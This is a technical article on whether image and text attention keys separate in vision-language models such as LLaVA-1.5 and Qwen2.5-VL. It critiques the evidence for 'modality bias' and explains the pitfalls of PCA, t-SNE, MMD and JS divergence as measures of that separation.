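# Separation of image and text keys in vision-language model attention, and the measurement of modality bias

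## How image and text tokens become keys in the same attention layer

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images, so it can answer questions about photographs, read scanned documents and describe charts. Researchers who study how these models work often use two open families, LLaVA, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Microsoft, and Qwen-VL, from Alibaba. In both, a vision encoder cuts the picture into pieces and turns each piece into a list of numbers. A much smaller network, the adapter, converts those lists into the format that the language model uses for words. The pieces of picture (image tokens) and the pieces of text (text tokens) then go through the language model's layers together in one sequence.

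A common complaint about vision-language models is that they rely on the text and neglect the image. In *Unveiling Intrinsic Text Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) proposed a cause inside the attention layers, where tokens exchange information. Each token has a vector called a key, which helps determine how much other tokens draw on it. They reported that the keys of image and text tokens form separate clusters, and argued that this separation makes the model favour text. Whether that conclusion follows depends on how the model computes and uses keys.

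### One picture and one question in LLaVA-1.5

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, which has a seven-billion-parameter version called LLaVA-1.5-7B. When a user gives this version a photograph of a street and the question "What colour is the bus?", the software resizes the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels. The vision encoder is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. It divides the photograph into a 24 by 24 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and produces a vector of 1,024 numbers for each of the 576 patches.

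An adapter then turns each image vector of 1,024 numbers into one of 4,096, the width of the language model, Vicuna-7B. In the first LLaVA, the adapter was a single linear layer, or one matrix multiplication. Liu and colleagues replaced it with a two-layer perceptron, which consists of a matrix, a non-linear function, and a second matrix. This slightly improved the score on GQA, a test of questions about everyday scenes, from 46.8 to 47.3. A tokenizer splits the text into words and fragments of words, and the model looks up a learned vector of 4,096 numbers for each one.

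LLaVA-1.5 places the system prompt first, then the image tokens, then the user's question (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *LLaVA-Mini*). If the system prompt and question total 50 tokens, the 576 image tokens fill 92 per cent of the sequence's 626 positions.

This sequence passes through 32 decoder layers. Each layer has an attention step, in which tokens take in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. A token's hidden state is the vector it carries from one layer to the next.

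### Queries, keys and values

In the attention step, the layer rescales each token's hidden state and multiplies it by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It compares each token's query with the keys of the other tokens to determine how much of their values that token takes in. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, each layer makes this comparison in 32 parallel heads, each using its own 128-number slice of the query and key.

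Within a head, the score between a query q and a key k is

score = q·k / √d

where q·k is the dot product (multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results) and d is the length of the vectors, here 128. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the size of the head. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum, so that the weights are positive and add up to one. The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

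A causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. In LLaVA-1.5, the image comes before the question, so the image tokens receive no information from the question. The question and answer tokens can attend to both image and text, so the dispute about text and image is mostly about the queries of these tokens.

For example, if d = 4 and the query is (2, 1, 0, 1), a text key of (2, 1, 0, 1) and an image key of (1, 1, 5, 1) give dot products of 6 and 4. Dividing by √4 = 2 gives scores of 3 and 2, which softmax turns into weights of 73 per cent for the text token and 27 per cent for the image token. The keys differ most in their third component, but this has no effect on the scores because the query's third component is zero. The difference in scores comes entirely from the first component, which is 2 in the text key and 1 in the image key.

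Adding two more image tokens with the same key lowers the text token's weight to 48 per cent. Each of the three image tokens gets about 17 per cent, for a total of 52 per cent. On the same scores, the text token therefore has more weight than any single image token but less than the image as a whole.

### One key matrix for both modalities

A layer does not have one key matrix for images and another for text. If W is the matrix and x the rescaled hidden state, the key is Wx for every token. The language model inside Qwen2.5-VL also adds a bias, a fixed vector b, as *ARWKV* (2025) notes in its description of Qwen2.5. But b is the same for all tokens, so it drops out of any comparison:

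image key − text key = (W x_image + b) − (W x_text + b) = W (x_image − x_text)

Any difference between the two keys at this point must therefore come from the hidden states that entered the layer. The matrix affects how much of that difference remains, because it can stretch some directions and flatten others. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it also reduces 3,584 numbers to 512, so many differences between hidden states do not appear in the keys.

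When image and text hidden states enter the first layer, they have not yet exchanged any information. A text token's key depends only on which word or fragment it is, so the same word produces the same key at any position. An image token's key depends on the adapter's output for its patch. In later layers, the hidden states also contain information from other tokens.

Zheng and colleagues reason that the language model learned its keys from text, so image keys fall outside the range it was trained on. This is a fair description of the model before multimodal training, but it may not describe the finished model. LLaVA-1.5's developers first trained only the adapter, on 558,000 image-text pairs, but in the second stage they also trained the language model, including its key matrices, on 665,000 examples. Qwen2.5-VL's developers used far more data, about 4.1 trillion tokens of mixed material,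 according to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025). After an initial stage for the vision encoder, they trained every component, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026).

### What happens between the projection and the score

Both LLaVA and Qwen-VL apply rotary position encoding to the product Wx before comparing it with the query. This encodes the token's position in the sequence. The layer groups the numbers in a key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. It rotates the queries in the same way, but not the values. The rotation changes a vector's direction without changing its length, and the resulting score depends on how far apart the two tokens are.

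Attention scores are computed from the rotated keys, but Zheng and colleagues recorded the keys before rotation, at the output of the key projection, and called them the "raw similarity basis used during inference". An image key at position 100 and a text key at position 620 are rotated by different angles, so the distance between them can grow or shrink. Position can also shift attention independently of modality. In *Don't Ask the LLM*, Shin, Lim and colleagues (2026) ranked image tokens by the attention they receive from the question and found that attention in the early layers is strongly biased towards tokens late in the image block. They link this bias to rotary encoding.

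Qwen2.5-VL applies rotary position encoding differently to image and text keys. Each token has three position numbers, for time, height and width. For a text token all three are equal, which is equivalent to ordinary rotary encoding. The tokens of a still image share one time number, while their height and width numbers depend on their place in the image. Differences between image and text keys therefore come only from the hidden states until the rotation, which adds differences from the position numbers.

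The two models also differ in how many keys they compute. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, each of the 32 heads has its own key of 128 numbers, for a total of 4,096 per token. Qwen2.5-VL-7B saves memory by sharing 4 key heads among its 28 query heads, as *Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads* (2025) explains, so its keys total only 512 numbers per token. Seven query heads share each key head, and the same image key may match the query from one head but not another. Zheng and colleagues analysed the full vectors of 4,096 or 512 numbers, although each head uses only 128 of those numbers. Distances in 512 dimensions are also not directly comparable with distances in 4,096.

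The newer Qwen3 models add a normalisation. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers dropped the bias and introduced query-key normalisation to keep training stable. For each token and head, the layer divides the key by its root mean square and multiplies by a learned scale γ, in the form that *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) gives:

normalised key = γ × key / √(mean of the squared entries + ε)

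with ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Queries get the same treatment, and the rotation comes afterwards. Two keys that point the same way, one ten times as long as the other, come out practically identical. In these models an image key cannot score low merely because it is short, and anyone who records keys at the projection will pick up differences in length that the next operation removes.

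### The adapters as their makers describe them

Qwen2.5-VL uses a vision encoder that its developers trained from scratch. The model joins the features of four neighbouring patches and passes them through a two-layer perceptron, so each token covers 28 by 28 pixels. A 336 by 336 pixel image becomes 144 tokens, compared with 576 in LLaVA-1.5. Zheng and colleagues wrongly describe Qwen2.5-VL as using a SigLIP encoder with a Q-Former, a small transformer that condenses an image into a fixed number of tokens. They also wrongly describe LLaVA-1.5 as using a linear adapter, as do Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) in *Counting Circuits*. The original LLaVA used a linear adapter, but version 1.5 does not.

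The error matters because Zheng and colleagues found a larger gap between image and text keys in LLaVA and attributed it to the "simple linear projection adaptor". Both models use a two-layer perceptron as the adaptor. They differ in the merging of patches, the encoder, the language model, the amount of training and the size of the keys, and comparing two finished models cannot separate the effects of these differences.

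Qwen3-VL keeps the two-layer design and takes its encoder from the SigLIP-2 family. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the model also takes features from three depths of the vision encoder, converts them with extra adapters, and adds them to the hidden states of the image tokens in the first three layers of the language model. This affects the image keys because the image tokens continue to receive visual input after they have joined the text.

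| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | CLIP ViT-L/14 | own design | SigLIP-2 |
| Adapter | two-layer perceptron | two-layer perceptron | two-layer perceptron, plus extra adapters for the first three layers |
| Patches per image token | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Decoder layers | 32 | 28 | 36 |
| Query heads / key heads | 32 / 32 | 28 / 4 | 32 / 8 |
| Key numbers per token | 4,096 | 512 | 1,024 |
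| Query-key normalisation | no | no | yes |

### The argument in five premises

The case that Zheng and colleagues make runs from the geometry of keys to the behaviour of the whole model. Written out, it has five premises:

1. Image keys and text keys follow different distributions.
2. Queries therefore match text keys better than image keys.
3. Text therefore receives more attention.
4. The model's answers therefore neglect the image.
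5. The cause lies in the architecture, and not only in the training data.

Both their experiments concern the first premise. They recorded keys but not queries, so they had no scores or attention weights to report. They also did not test whether answers change with the image.

The second premise does not follow from the first. A dot product gives a higher score to a key that is longer or points more closely along the query, regardless of how typical the key is. In the example above, changing the image key from (1, 1, 5, 1) to (6, 1, 5, 1) moves it further from the text key but raises its score from 2 to 7, well above the text key's 3. The third premise is ambiguous because "more" could mean per token or in total. Testing the fifth would require models that differ in only one of architecture and training data, and LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL differ in both.

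### Three uses of "modality bias"

"Modality bias" can refer to several of these steps, which is part of the trouble. Zheng and colleagues use it for the first premise, that image and text keys occupy separate regions. A plainer name for this is "key separation".

Other authors study attention bias, where text tokens receive more attention than image tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that in the deeper layers of several LLaVA models, over 80 per cent of the attention goes to the instruction tokens. This figure is a total, whereas other measures, such as the Modality Dominance Index, compare averages per token. When Zhang and colleagues removed all image tokens from the later layers only, LLaVA-1.5 kept most of its performance. They concluded that the text tokens had already absorbed the visual information in the early layers, so they do not treat their figure as a sign that the model makes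 little use of the image.

The third meaning of "modality bias" is text reliance, where the answer depends on the text when it should depend on the image. Xu Zheng's group mostly uses the phrase this way in *MLLMs are Deeply Affected by Modality Bias* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025); Xinhan Zheng leads the separate group that studied keys. Xu Zheng's group gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B four-option questions from MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level problems with pictures, and then replaced the pictures with blank white ones. Accuracy fell from 48.3 to 34.9 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The model can evidently answer some questions from the text alone, but the 13-point drop means that the pictures were contributing to its answers. A score on blank images doesn't measure how far the model ignores a real one. The group attributes the bias mainly to unbalanced data, stronger language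 components and training objectives that favour text. At least two of these three factors concern how developers train the models rather than how attention works.

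## What it means for two sets of keys to be separated, and what PCA and t-SNE can show

Zheng and colleagues wrote that image and text keys "occupy markedly distinct subspaces". In mathematics, a subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent that passes through the origin. Zheng and colleagues used two-dimensional plots and two statistical distances, MMD and JS divergence, but did not measure subspaces in this sense. They seem to mean that the keys lie in separate regions, which could also mean several things.

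### Five kinds of separation

1. Different means: the average image key differs from the average text key.
2. Different spans: image keys vary along directions in which text keys hardly vary, and vice versa. A group's span is the set of directions that its keys cover.
3. Linear separability: a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a hyperplane in more) has all the image keys on one side and all the text keys on the other.
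4. Different distributions: the groups differ in any respect, such as mean, spread or shape. This is the loosest condition, and any of the others normally implies it.
5. Unmixed neighbourhoods: the keys closest to an image key are mostly image keys, and the keys closest to a text key are mostly text keys.

Suppose each key has only two numbers. Image keys scatter around (5, 0) and text keys around (−5, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in both directions. The means are 10 apart, a vertical line through zero separates the groups, and each key's nearest neighbours come from its own group. But both groups vary in both directions, so they span the same subspace, which is the whole plane.

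Suppose ten image keys lie on the horizontal axis, at (±1, 0) to (±5, 0), and ten text keys lie on the vertical axis, at (0, ±1) to (0, ±5). Both groups have their mean at the origin, and their spans are perpendicular. No straight line can classify more than 15 of the 20 keys correctly. A vertical line at 0.5, for example, has all ten text keys on its left, but also five of the image keys. Each key's nearest neighbour is still in its own group. The closest key to (1, 0) is (2, 0), at a distance of 1, while the closest text keys are 1.41 away.

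Only the second example has distinct subspaces in the mathematical sense, and only the first has the gap most readers would imagine. Linearly separable sets can also have mixed neighbourhoods. If each set of keys forms a row, and the two rows are parallel and half a unit apart, with one unit between keys in the same row, a line can divide the rows even though each key's nearest neighbour is in the other row.

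None of the five conditions determines which group receives more attention, because that also depends on the queries.

### Principal angles

Principal angles measure how far two spans differ. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one span and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that pair, and so on. To compute them, researchers find the k main directions of each group, make them the columns of two matrices U and V, and take the singular values of UᵀV. These are the cosines of the angles, where 1 means a shared direction and 0 means perpendicular ones. The first example above gives cosines of 1 and 1, and the second gives a single cosine of 0.

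The result depends on k, the number of directions kept per group. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and Ding, 2026) keeps 30. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) keeps enough to exceed a set share of the variance, such as 99 per cent, and counts a dimension as shared when its cosine is very close to 1.

Large angles are also easy to get by chance. *Keep It CALM* (2026) defines overlap as the average squared cosine and gives k/d as the expected overlap of two random subspaces, where d is the number of dimensions. With k = 30, this is 0.7 per cent for LLaVA-1.5-7B's keys, which have 4,096 dimensions, and 5.9 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B's, which have 512. Two unrelated sets of directions are almost perpendicular in LLaVA, so a claim that image and text keys have distinct spans has to be checked against this baseline.

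A small number of text tokens has a similar effect. LLaVA-1.5-7B typically has only about 30 text tokens after the image, according to *When Vision Becomes Text* (2026), so these tokens can span at most 30 directions. Even the 30 directions that best fit the image tokens usually capture only 40 to 70 per cent of their variation, so at least 30 to 60 per cent must lie outside the text span, however similar the two modalities are. Thousands of tokens cause the opposite problem, because both groups will normally fill all the available dimensions and every angle between them will be zero.

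A small first angle can also be misleading, because it can occur when the image tokens carry no information about the image. Wang and colleagues replaced the image tokens of 13 models with random noise of the same length. Accuracy on MMBench, a multiple-choice test about images, fell by 38 to 50 percentage points, but the median first cosine between image and text hidden states rose from 0.705 to 0.830, so the first angle shrank. They attribute this to the feed-forward layers, whose shared weights push both kinds of token towards the same few directions. The later cosines were more useful for distinguishing the two conditions, as the drop from the first cosine to the second was larger with noise in all 13 models. These measurements are of hidden states, but the same caution applies to keys.

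### Why a linear classifier needs held-out data

To test linear separability, researchers train a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the key by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. For keys of d numbers, the classifier has d + 1 adjustable values and can fit any labelling of d + 1 keys, unless some of them coincide or line up exactly. In LLaVA, d + 1 is 4,097. The example prompt about the bus had only 626 tokens, so a perfect boundary would normally exist even if its keys were labelled "image" and "text" at random. In Qwen2.5-VL, d + 1 is 513, and even with 1,026 randomly placed keys, a perfect boundary exists for half of all possible labellings.

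The classifier's accuracy therefore has to be measured on keys it did not see in training. If the labels were random and the groups were equal in size, it would get about half of those keys right.

It would be better to hold out whole pictures and all copies of certain words than to split the tokens at random. Some text keys are exact copies of one another, and a random split would put copies in both the training and the test set. Repeated words have identical first-layer keys before rotation. In LLaVA, a fixed system prompt comes before the image, so its keys are the same in every layer for every question.

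High accuracy on held-out keys doesn't show that the groups are far apart. Suppose keys have 4,096 numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the image and text means are 10 apart, with the gap spread evenly over all the numbers. The best linear classifier would misclassify fewer than one key in a million. But the typical distance between two keys would be 90.5 within a group and 91.1 between groups, a difference of 0.6 per cent.

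### PCA step by step

Zheng and colleagues prepared their keys for plotting with principal component analysis (PCA). They first standardised each dimension by subtracting its mean across tokens and dividing by its standard deviation. PCA then finds the direction in which the keys vary most, which is the first component. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance perpendicular to all earlier ones. Projecting a key onto the components gives one coordinate for each. Zheng and colleagues kept 50 components per layer.

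They standardised the keys "to mitigate scale differences between modalities", but standardising does not do this if it uses the same mean and standard deviation for image and text keys. If image keys vary ten times as much as text keys in some dimension, they still will afterwards. Standardising does change the balance between dimensions. A dimension with tiny values barely affects an attention score, but after standardisation it counts as much as any other.

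Standardisation can even hide a gap. In the example with clouds at +5 and −5, the horizontal axis has a variance of 26 and the vertical axis a variance of 1, so the first component is horizontal and holds 96 per cent of the total variance. After standardisation both variances are 1, so the first component need not be horizontal, and a plot of that component alone might miss the gap.

A PCA plot is a projection, so two groups that are apart in the plot are also apart in the full space, but groups that overlap in the plot may be apart in a direction it leaves out. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from human genetics, in which one population overlapped with others on the first two components but was separate on the third. The first two components held only 5.8 per cent of the variance in that dataset, compared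 with 49.1 per cent in a dataset of mouse brain cells. The review recommends reporting this share when a plot matters to the argument.

Zheng and colleagues do not report how much variance their 50 components retained. In the example with 4,096 numbers and a gap of 10, 50 components would retain 1.8 per cent of the variance. PCA would keep the direction of the gap, because the keys vary most along it, and discard 4,046 directions in which the groups do not differ. Typical distances would fall to 10 within a group and 14.1 between groups, so the difference between the two distances would grow from 0.6 per cent to 41 per cent.

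Real keys are unlikely to vary so evenly, so 50 components probably hold much more of their variance. The share may also differ between the models, since 50 is about a tenth of the number of dimensions in Qwen2.5-VL's keys but 1.2 per cent of the number in LLaVA's. Without the share for each model, readers cannot tell how much of the separation was present in the full keys.

### t-SNE step by step

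The plots themselves come from t-SNE, a method that van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008). It tries to keep close neighbours together in two dimensions. For each point i, it first turns distances into the probabilities of choosing each other point j as a neighbour:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

where the sum runs over all points except i. The width σᵢ determines how quickly the probability falls with distance, and each point has its own. The user chooses a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that should count, and the algorithm adjusts each σᵢ to match it. Van der Maaten and Hinton suggest values between 5 and 50. Zheng and colleagues used 30 on samples of up to 50,000 tokens, so about 30 keys in a sample of that size set the scale around each key.

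The algorithm then averages p(j|i) and p(i|j), so that each pair of points has one value, and places the points at random near the centre of a plane. It computes similar probabilities for the points on the plane:

q(i,j) = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

where the sum runs over all pairs. It moves the points step by step to bring the two sets of probabilities closer together. The penalty is large for drawing close neighbours far apart and small for drawing distant points close together.

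The formula for q falls off more slowly with distance than the one for p, which lets moderately distant points move much further apart on the plane. The slower fall-off is meant to keep points from crowding together in the middle, since a plane can't reproduce all the distances possible in higher dimensions. For example, eleven points can all be the same distance from one another in ten dimensions but not in two. Van der Maaten and Hinton also multiplied the original probabilities by 4 for the first 50 steps, which tends to form tight clusters with wide spaces between them.

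### Why sizes and gaps in a t-SNE plot mean little

Because each point has its own σ, t-SNE removes differences in density. If a point's three neighbours are at distances of 1, 2 and 3, σ = 2 gives them probabilities of 49, 33 and 18 per cent. If the distances are 10, 20 and 30 instead, the same perplexity gives σ = 20 and the same probabilities.

In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) used t-SNE to plot two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and the two appeared about the same size. So the "compact clusters" of image keys that Zheng and colleagues describe in their plots are not evidence that the keys are close together. To show that, they would need to measure the spread of the keys directly.

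The gaps between clusters in a t-SNE plot are also unreliable. Wattenberg and colleagues tested t-SNE on three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. At low perplexities the clusters looked equally far apart, while a perplexity of 50 showed the distances well. With 200 points per cluster, no perplexity they tried showed the distances well. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that papers still often treat the gaps in such plots as real distances.

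Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved a more general result in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. Adding the same constant C to every squared distance multiplies each term in the numerator and denominator of the formula for p by exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), so the factor cancels. With C = 9,999, distances of 1 and 10 become 100 and about 100.5, but the possible t-SNE plots stay the same. A t-SNE plot can therefore show two perfectly separate clusters when their separation in the data is arbitrarily weak.

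This matters for long vectors such as keys. Bergam and colleagues sampled points from two distinct Gaussian clouds that overlapped in distance, in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions increased, the distances between points became nearly equal, but the t-SNE plots hardly changed. Running PCA first breaks the exact cancellation, but they still found similar plots for data with very different degrees of separation.

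t-SNE can also hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points from two clouds in 2,000 dimensions and added one point at the mean of all 400. The two clusters then disappeared from the t-SNE plot but remained in the PCA plot.

A t-SNE plot can also change with the starting positions of its points. Zheng and colleagues report a single run because they fixed the random seed. This makes the plot repeatable, but it does not show that another seed would give a similar one. Van der Maaten and Hinton found little variation in quality between runs, so this is probably a smaller problem than the others. Even so, agreement between runs would not prove that a pattern is real, because t-SNE plots can be very stable even when they fit noise (*Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, 2026).

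### What each plot can support, and better checks

| Condition | Clear gap in a PCA plot | Separate clusters in a t-SNE plot | Better check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different means | Supports it | Does not show it | Distance between the means, relative to the spread within each group |
| Different spans | Does not show it | Does not show it | All principal angles, with the k/d baseline |
| Linear separability | Supports it for the plotted keys | Does not show it | Linear classifier on held-out pictures and words |
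| Different distributions | Supports it | Suggests it | A statistical distance with a baseline |
| Unmixed neighbourhoods | Does not show it | Suggests it | Share of each key's neighbours that belong to the other modality |

t-SNE tries to preserve neighbourhoods, so a t-SNE plot is most informative about those. In Zheng and colleagues' plots, the neighbourhoods are computed from the 50 PCA coordinates rather than the full keys.

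Counting neighbours in the full key space would avoid this problem. Van der Maaten and Hinton ran a similar test on images of handwritten digits, predicting each digit from its nearest neighbour. The error on held-out images was 5.75 per cent with the 784 pixel values and 5.13 per cent with the two t-SNE coordinates. The digits were slightly easier to tell apart in the plot than in the data, which is a reason not to count neighbours in the plot.

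The count also needs a baseline, which is the count expected if image and text keys were perfectly mixed. In the LLaVA prompt with 576 image tokens and 50 text tokens, a perfectly mixed neighbourhood of 30 keys would contain about 28 image keys and 2 text keys. An image key with 28 image neighbours would not be evidence of separation, but a text key with 28 text neighbours would be strong evidence, provided they were not copies of the same word.

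## How the distance between image keys and text keys is measured

Zheng and colleagues plotted the keys and also compared image keys with text keys using two statistical distances, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. Each reduces the two sets of keys to one number, which is zero when the underlying distributions are identical. How far the number is above zero depends on the keys, but also on the number of tokens and on settings such as kernel width or the number of histogram bins.

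### MMD with a Gaussian kernel

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed MMD into a test of whether two samples come from different distributions. It needs a kernel, a function that measures how similar two points are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²)

Two identical keys have a similarity of 1, and the similarity falls towards 0 as they move apart. The number γ sets how fast it falls. With image keys x and text keys y,

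MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

The three averages cover pairs of image keys, pairs of text keys, and mixed pairs. MMD is large when keys are much more similar to keys of their own modality than to keys of the other.

Suppose each key is a single number, the image keys are 0 and 1, the text keys are 2 and 3, and γ is 0.5. Two keys that are 1 apart have a similarity of 0.607. Counting each key's similarity of 1 with itself, the average similarity within each group is (1 + 1 + 0.607 + 0.607) / 4 = 0.803. The four image-text pairs have similarities of 0.135, 0.011, 0.607 and 0.135, which average 0.222. MMD² is 0.803 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.222 = 1.162, so MMD is 1.08. With this kernel, MMD cannot exceed √2, or about 1.41.

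Gretton and colleagues explain that with a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Differences in mean, spread or shape can all raise it, and the MMD alone isn't enough to tell which one did. They also define a "witness function", which helps identify the difference. Its value at any point is proportional to the point's average similarity to the image keys minus its average similarity to the text keys. Plotting it along one direction would show where image keys are denser and where text keys are.

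### What the bandwidth does

The bandwidth is the distance over which the kernel treats two keys as similar, and a larger γ makes it narrower. Zheng and colleagues used the default γ of *rbf_kernel*, a function in the Python library scikit-learn. The default is 1 divided by the number of features, or 1/50 for their 50 PCA components. At that setting, a squared distance of 50 gives a similarity of 0.37, and a squared distance of 500 gives about 0.00005.

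The default suits coordinates with a variance of about 1. The average squared distance between two random keys is twice their total variance, so with 50 such coordinates it is 100, and the similarity at that distance is 0.14. But PCA coordinates normally have very unequal variances, which can be large for the first few coordinates. Zheng and colleagues standardised the keys before PCA, giving each dimension a variance of 1, so the full keys have a total variance of 4,096 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 512 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

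If the 50 components kept half of this variance, the average squared distance would be 4,096 in LLaVA and 512 in Qwen2.5-VL. The similarity at that distance would be about 0.00004 in Qwen2.5-VL and practically zero (below 10⁻³⁵) in LLaVA. Unless the researchers rescaled the coordinates after PCA, the same γ would give a much narrower kernel, relative to the distances between keys, in LLaVA than in Qwen2.5-VL. MMD could still be informative within each model, because keys in a tight cluster could be close enough to count as similar, but a comparison of MMD between the two models would be hard to interpret.

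### The floor of the biased estimate

The calculation with four keys used what statisticians call the biased estimate, which pairs each key with itself as well as with the others. Among m image keys there are m² ordered pairs, and m of them are a key paired with itself. If the kernel is so narrow that all other similarities vanish, the average within the image group is m/m², or 1/m. The average within the text group is 1/n, and the average for mixed pairs is 0. The result is

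MMD = √(1/m + 1/n)

whatever the two distributions are. Two samples of the same text would give this value, and so would image and text keys that are a million units apart.

Zheng and colleagues used samples of up to 50,000 tokens. If half were image tokens and half text tokens, m and n would both be 25,000 and the floor would be √(2/25,000) = 0.0089. Splitting one modality's 25,000 tokens into halves of 12,500 raises the floor to 0.0126. A control made from these halves would have a larger MMD than the image-text comparison purely because it has fewer tokens.

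A value far above the floor can't arise in this way, because it requires many similar pairs within at least one group and fewer between the groups. For two equal-sized samples from the same distribution, Gretton and colleagues derived a threshold that the biased estimate exceeds at most 5 per cent of the time. With a Gaussian kernel, the threshold is about 3.4 times √(2/m), where m is the number of tokens per group. This gives 0.031 for 25,000 tokens and 0.044 for 12,500. The threshold is conservative, but it assumes that the tokens are independent.

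### Choosing a better bandwidth and removing the bias

The most common way to fix a badly chosen bandwidth is the median heuristic, which sets the width σ to the median distance between points in the combined sample. In the usual form of the kernel, γ = 1/(2σ²). If the median squared distance is 500, γ becomes 1/1,000, and two keys at that distance have a similarity of 0.61 instead of 0.00005.

Gretton and colleagues chose the median as a compromise between a kernel so narrow that no two points are similar and one so wide that all points are, because MMD cannot distinguish distributions at either extreme. Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017), in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*, call the median "a safe choice under many circumstances", but add that there is little theoretical understanding of why it works.

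Setting σ to the median distance between keys can go wrong when the groups differ greatly in size. In the LLaVA prompt with 576 image tokens and 50 text tokens, 85 per cent of all pairs consist of two image tokens, so the median mostly reflects distances within the image. Sampling equal numbers of image and text tokens avoids this. The median also changes from layer to layer. Refitting σ at each layer measures the gap relative to that layer's overall scale, while a fixed σ uses the same scale for every layer but may be too narrow for layers with widely spread keys.

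A simple check is to report MMD at several bandwidths. Another option is to combine them, as Zheng and colleagues do in *MaLoRA*, a later paper on training models to bring their image and text keys closer together. Their kernel is a weighted sum of several kernels.

The unbiased estimate of MMD² corrects the floor. It leaves out the pairs of a key with itself and divides by m(m − 1) and n(n − 1) instead of m² and n². With the four keys at 0, 1, 2 and 3, this gives 0.607 + 0.607 − 0.444 = 0.77, compared with 1.16 for the biased version. If the text keys were also at 0 and 1, it would give −0.39. The estimate can be negative, although a squared distance can't, because it must sometimes fall below zero to average zero when the true value is zero.

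When all similarities between different keys vanish, the unbiased estimate is 0, while the biased one is at its floor, a misleading positive number. The 0 does not mean that the distributions are equal, and only a wider kernel can show whether they are. Zheng and colleagues do not state which estimate they used.

### JS divergence

JS divergence compares two probability distributions, P and Q, with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

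JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

where D(P‖M) = Σ P log(P/M), summed over all possible outcomes. If P puts all its probability in the first of two bins and Q splits it equally, then P = (1, 0), Q = (0.5, 0.5) and M = (0.75, 0.25). With logarithms to base 2, D(P‖M) is 0.415 and D(Q‖M) is 0.208, so the divergence is 0.31 bits.

If a key is equally likely to be drawn from the image keys or the text keys, JS divergence is the average amount of information it provides about which group it came from. The divergence is 0 bits if the two distributions are identical and 1 bit if they do not overlap.

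Two normal curves with a variance of 1 and means two units apart have a JS divergence of about 0.49 bits. A boundary halfway between the means would put 16 per cent of the points on the wrong side. The divergence reaches its maximum of 1 bit once the distributions no longer overlap, so a value of 1 bit could correspond to a small gap or a large one.

Published values can be hard to compare because some programs use natural logarithms and some return the square root of the divergence, called the JS distance. SciPy, another Python library, returns the square root, and its documentation gives 0.4645 for the two-bin example, calculated with natural logarithms. A GitHub user pointed out that a different package returns the divergence itself under the name "distance".

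| Version | Two normal curves, two units apart | No overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence, base 2 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Divergence, natural logarithms | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Square root, base 2 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Square root, natural logarithms | 0.58 | 0.83 |

Zheng and colleagues do not say whether they took the square root of the divergence. Their highest value, 0.86, is impossible with natural logarithms, so they must have used base 2. If 0.86 is a square root, the divergence itself is 0.74 bits.

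### Random projections and histograms

The formula for JS divergence requires probabilities, but the researchers have only a sample of keys. In one dimension, they can estimate the probabilities by dividing the range into bins and counting the keys in each. In 50 dimensions, ten bins per dimension would produce 10⁵⁰ cells, nearly all empty.

Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem with random projections. They drew a random direction and projected every key onto it, so that each key became one number. They then made a histogram of the image keys and another of the text keys, using the same bins, and computed the JS divergence between the two. They repeated this for ten directions, which makes the result less dependent on a single draw.

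Projection discards information, so the true divergence along a line cannot be larger than the divergence in the full space, and it can be much smaller. For example, two round clouds in 50 dimensions, with a variance of 1 in every direction and centres two units apart, have a full divergence of 0.49 bits. The average divergence along random lines is only about 0.014 bits, because a random direction is usually almost perpendicular to the line between their centres. A low value from random projections is therefore weak evidence that two sets of keys overlap.

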